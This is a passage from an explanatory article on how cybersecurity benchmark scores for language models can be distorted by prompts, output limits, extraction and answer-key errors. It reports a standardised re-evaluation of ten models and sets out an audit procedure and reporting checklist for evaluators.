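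Judged against the standardised score, the readable-only score was far too high in the first case, nearly right in the second and far too low in the third. An evaluator should report the score over all questions and the share of replies that were readable. If that share is low, the evaluator should fix the run before drawing conclusions about the model.

A reply with no answer counts as wrong, but if a request never reached the model, the test failed and the evaluator should send the request again. Similarly, Berriche and colleagues turned off the content filters on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 so that questions blocked for mentioning hacking wouldn't lower the score. That was sensible for measuring what the models know, but someone testing a product that runs with filters should leave them on and count the blocked requests separately.

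### Scores and rankings under one protocol

Berriche and colleagues then ran all eight benchmarks through their own harness, Sayf-Eval. It kept the questions and reference answers but used consistent prompts, run settings and marking wherever the task allowed. The average score across the ten models rose on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original average | Standardised average | Change in points |
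|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | 59.4% | 92.3% | +32.9 |
| SecEval | 39.3% | 71.4% | +32.1 |
| SecBench | 59.8% | 81.9% | +22.1 |
| SECURE | 72.7% | 88.2% | +15.5 |
| MMLU-CS (computer security) | 68.8% | 83.0% | +14.2 |
| AthenaBench | 48.0% | 58.3% | +10.3 |
| RedSage-Bench | 75.2% | 84.6% | +9.4 |
| CTI-Bench | 45.7% | 47.0% | +1.3 |

Gemma-4's average on CTI-Bench fell only slightly, from 52.6% to 51.2%, because larger changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Its replies became far better, but the false 100% score disappeared at the same time.

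The open models made most of the gains. GPT-5.4's and Sonnet 4.6's scores each changed by less than two points on five of the eight benchmarks. Some scores fell, including Sonnet 4.6's on SecEval (from 78.0% to 71.8%), so the standardised protocol was not the best one for every model.

Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Berriche and colleagues name GPT-5.4 as the exception, but their rank changes for SecEval are consistent only if GPT-5.4 started in first place, where its repaired score of 81.4% would put it. With its original score of 0.3%, it would have climbed from last place to first, and all ten models would have moved at least three places.

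On MMLU-CS, the four security models fell three to seven places under the standardised protocol. Primus-Nemotron fell from first to eighth, so a company that chose a specialised model from the original ranking might have paid for an advantage that didn't exist. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.47 on this benchmark, 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the others.

The researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times to see whether the choice of questions could explain these changes. Every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They did not rerun the models, so this test doesn't cover variation in a model's answers to the same question.

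They also measured the effects of new replies and new marking separately. On five of the eight benchmarks, the new replies changed the ranking more than the new marking did. The difference was largest on AthenaBench. Rankings there before and after the change of prompts and run settings had a correlation of only 0.34, while rankings before and after the change of marking were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. Re-scoring the old replies would therefore have left most of the distortion in the AthenaBench ranking in place.

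### Reasons for caution

Berriche and colleagues audited only security benchmarks, which may be unusually fragile. Many security answers are long codes in a fixed notation, and extraction software has more chances to fail on these than on a single letter. Faults in token limits and stop sequences could occur in any field.

Some of the "original" scores partly depend on the researchers' own reconstructions. SecBench came without a prompt, run settings or extraction code, so the researchers supplied them. The 22-point gain on SecBench is therefore the difference between their reconstruction and their standardised version. SECURE also lacked extraction code, so they reconstructed the extraction rule. Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options on SECURE, and this rule took the first letter of the list as its answer.

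The MMLU-CS result deserves less weight than its striking correlation suggests, because the test has only 100 questions and the original scores come from written replies. The official method instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters.

Berriche and colleagues list four of their standardisation choices as debatable: using a language model to read answers, counting unreadable replies as wrong, giving no partial credit, and scoring written replies instead of probabilities. Partial credit matters when a model has to name the group behind an attack. In one case, Llama-3.3 answered Transparent Tribe when the reference answer was SideCopy, a related group. CTI-Bench publishes two scores, and Llama-3.3 gets 70% on the one that gives credit for such answers and 44% on the one that doesn't. Which rule is better depends on whether a security team would find the related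 name useful.

The standardised marking depends on an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested. When Sonnet 4.6 re-marked the other nine models' replies, the two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts, and GPT-5.4's scores under the two judges differed by only 0.22 points. People found no errors in a random sample of 80 verdicts and seven in a sample of 120 difficult ones. The judge is therefore unlikely to have caused the large changes, though it could change the order of two models with close scores.

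A score can also remain low after standardisation and still be misleading. On CTI-Bench's task of listing the attack techniques in a report, the best model scored 8.3% both before and after standardisation. On AthenaBench's version of the task, Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.2% before and 79.2% after. The CTI-Bench task has 60 questions and reportedly covers 397 techniques, so a typical answer probably contains more than six. The standardised protocol kept the rule that one missing technique makes the whole answer wrong.

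### A procedure for auditing a score

The same checks work on a smaller scale, for one model and one benchmark.

1. Run a small batch and read the raw replies. Save the exact text sent to the model and everything that came back, including error messages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a hosting company may serve a model in a degraded form. A large gap in either direction is a reason to investigate before paying for the full run.

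2. Sort the replies and count them. The useful groups are readable answers, empty replies, replies cut off by a limit, complete replies with no readable answer, refusals, and failed requests. Count them separately for each model, since an average would have hidden the fact that SecEval's token limit blocked only GPT-5.4.

3. Check a sample by hand, including replies that two marking methods score differently. Draw the rest at random, because only a random sample can go straight into the correction formula given earlier. The disputed replies contain too many errors by design.

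4. Vary one setting at a time, starting with those that need only re-scoring. Try another extraction rule, another marking rule and a total that includes every question.

5. Re-run a sample of questions with one change to the prompt, the output limit, the stop sequence or the temperature. Repeat the unchanged version too, for comparison.

6. Apply all the plausible repairs together. If two faults can each prevent an answer, as the line break and the 100-token limit probably could for Qwen3.6, fixing either one alone may appear to do nothing. If the joint repair raises the score, take the changes out one by one to see which are necessary.

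7. Look for errors in the answer key. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half the models chose the same "wrong" answer. An automated check of 998 of them against authoritative sources found the key wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. One question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data, and the key says 60 bytes instead of 52. Agreement between models is therefore a good way to choose questions for checking, but a bad reason to change the key.

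The raw replies often point to the cause.

| What the evaluator sees | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The same error message for every question | The service rejects a setting | Correct the setting and re-run |
| Empty replies, or replies that end at the first line break | A stop sequence | Remove it, raise the limit and re-run |
| Replies that break off at the same length | The output limit | Raise it and re-run |
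| Replies that copy the prompt's wording | A placeholder or unclear instruction | Reword it and re-run |
| Nonsense, or one phrase without end | The chat template or the serving software, or a model stuck in a loop | Check the set-up, then re-run |
| Right answers that score zero | The extraction or marking rule | Re-score |
| A total smaller than the number of questions | The program drops unreadable replies | Re-score over all questions |
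| One answer to a question that says "select the correct answers" | The instruction and the question conflict | State how many answers are allowed and re-run |
| Most models give the same "wrong" answer | The answer key | Check the question by hand |

SecEval had the second-to-last fault. The eight models with readable replies gave a single letter 10% to 33% of the time on its 927 questions with several right answers, and got no credit for it, even when that letter was one of the right ones.

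### What a report should state

A report needs enough detail for a reader to tell a weak model from a failed test. That means stating:

- who ran the test, and whether they also developed the model
- the exact model version, the company or software that served it, the date and the reasoning setting
- the version of the benchmark, the number of questions scored, and any left out
- the full prompt, including standing instructions and worked examples
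- the output limit, stop sequences and temperature and, for an agent, the scaffold, tools and total budget
- the extractor or judge, its own prompt and settings, and how well it agreed with people
- the number of empty, cut-off, unreadable, refused and failed replies, and how each kind entered the total
- the uncertainty, the number of repeated runs, and the sources of variation that the interval covers

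Berriche and colleagues propose publishing much of this as an "evaluation pipeline card" for each task, because tasks within one benchmark can follow different rules. The card describes the protocol, and a separate record of each run gives the model's identity, the date and the scores, so many results can refer to one card. Their card is especially thorough on extraction and invalid replies, but it has no entry for scaffolds or tools, which their question-and-answer tasks didn't need.

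The International Network's guide recommends several practices that the card leaves out. Evaluators should record which settings they tried and rejected, whether the model's safeguards were on, and any output in which the model identifies the task as a test. They should also keep the judge's logs as well as the model's. The guide mostly leaves agent tests to other documents, and it says that nobody has settled which of these practices an evaluator with little money should put first. Saving the raw replies is a good candidate, because it costs little and lets other people re-score the test later.

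NIST's voluntary draft guidance covers both language models and agents, and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. Public comment closed on 31 March 2026. CAISI has separately tested a statistical method, generalised linear mixed models, on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

A common file format would let software compare such reports. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes one with five blocks: the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the run settings, the scores, and optional data on each question. The score block records whether a higher number is better, which matters because CTI-Bench and AthenaBench score the same prediction task in opposite directions. Converters translate logs from three widely used harnesses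 into the format. By May 2026, the shared database held more than 200,000 results. It includes both of the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B from the leaderboard dispute, with the details of each test.

Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records because a strict format would have excluded most older results. The record marks unknown settings as missing instead of filling in defaults. The format has fields for uncertainty and individual replies, but a record can be valid without the replies, and then nobody can re-score it. The format makes gaps visible, and evaluators can use the pipeline card and the International Network's guide to avoid them.

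Gemma-4's result on the flaw-category task shows how much one sentence can convey. A weak report would say:

> Gemma-4 scored 0.2% on root-cause mapping, so it cannot classify software flaws.

An adequate one would say:

> Gemma-4-31B got 2 of 1,000 questions right (0.2%; 95% interval 0.05% to 0.7%) when run locally with CTI-Bench's own prompt and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The extraction program found no answer in the other 998 replies, so this run does not measure how well the model classifies software flaws.

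The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from which questions were in the test. It is far from 70.9%, the model's score under the standardised protocol, so a reader who saw the interval without the count of unreadable replies would be more confident in the wrong conclusion.
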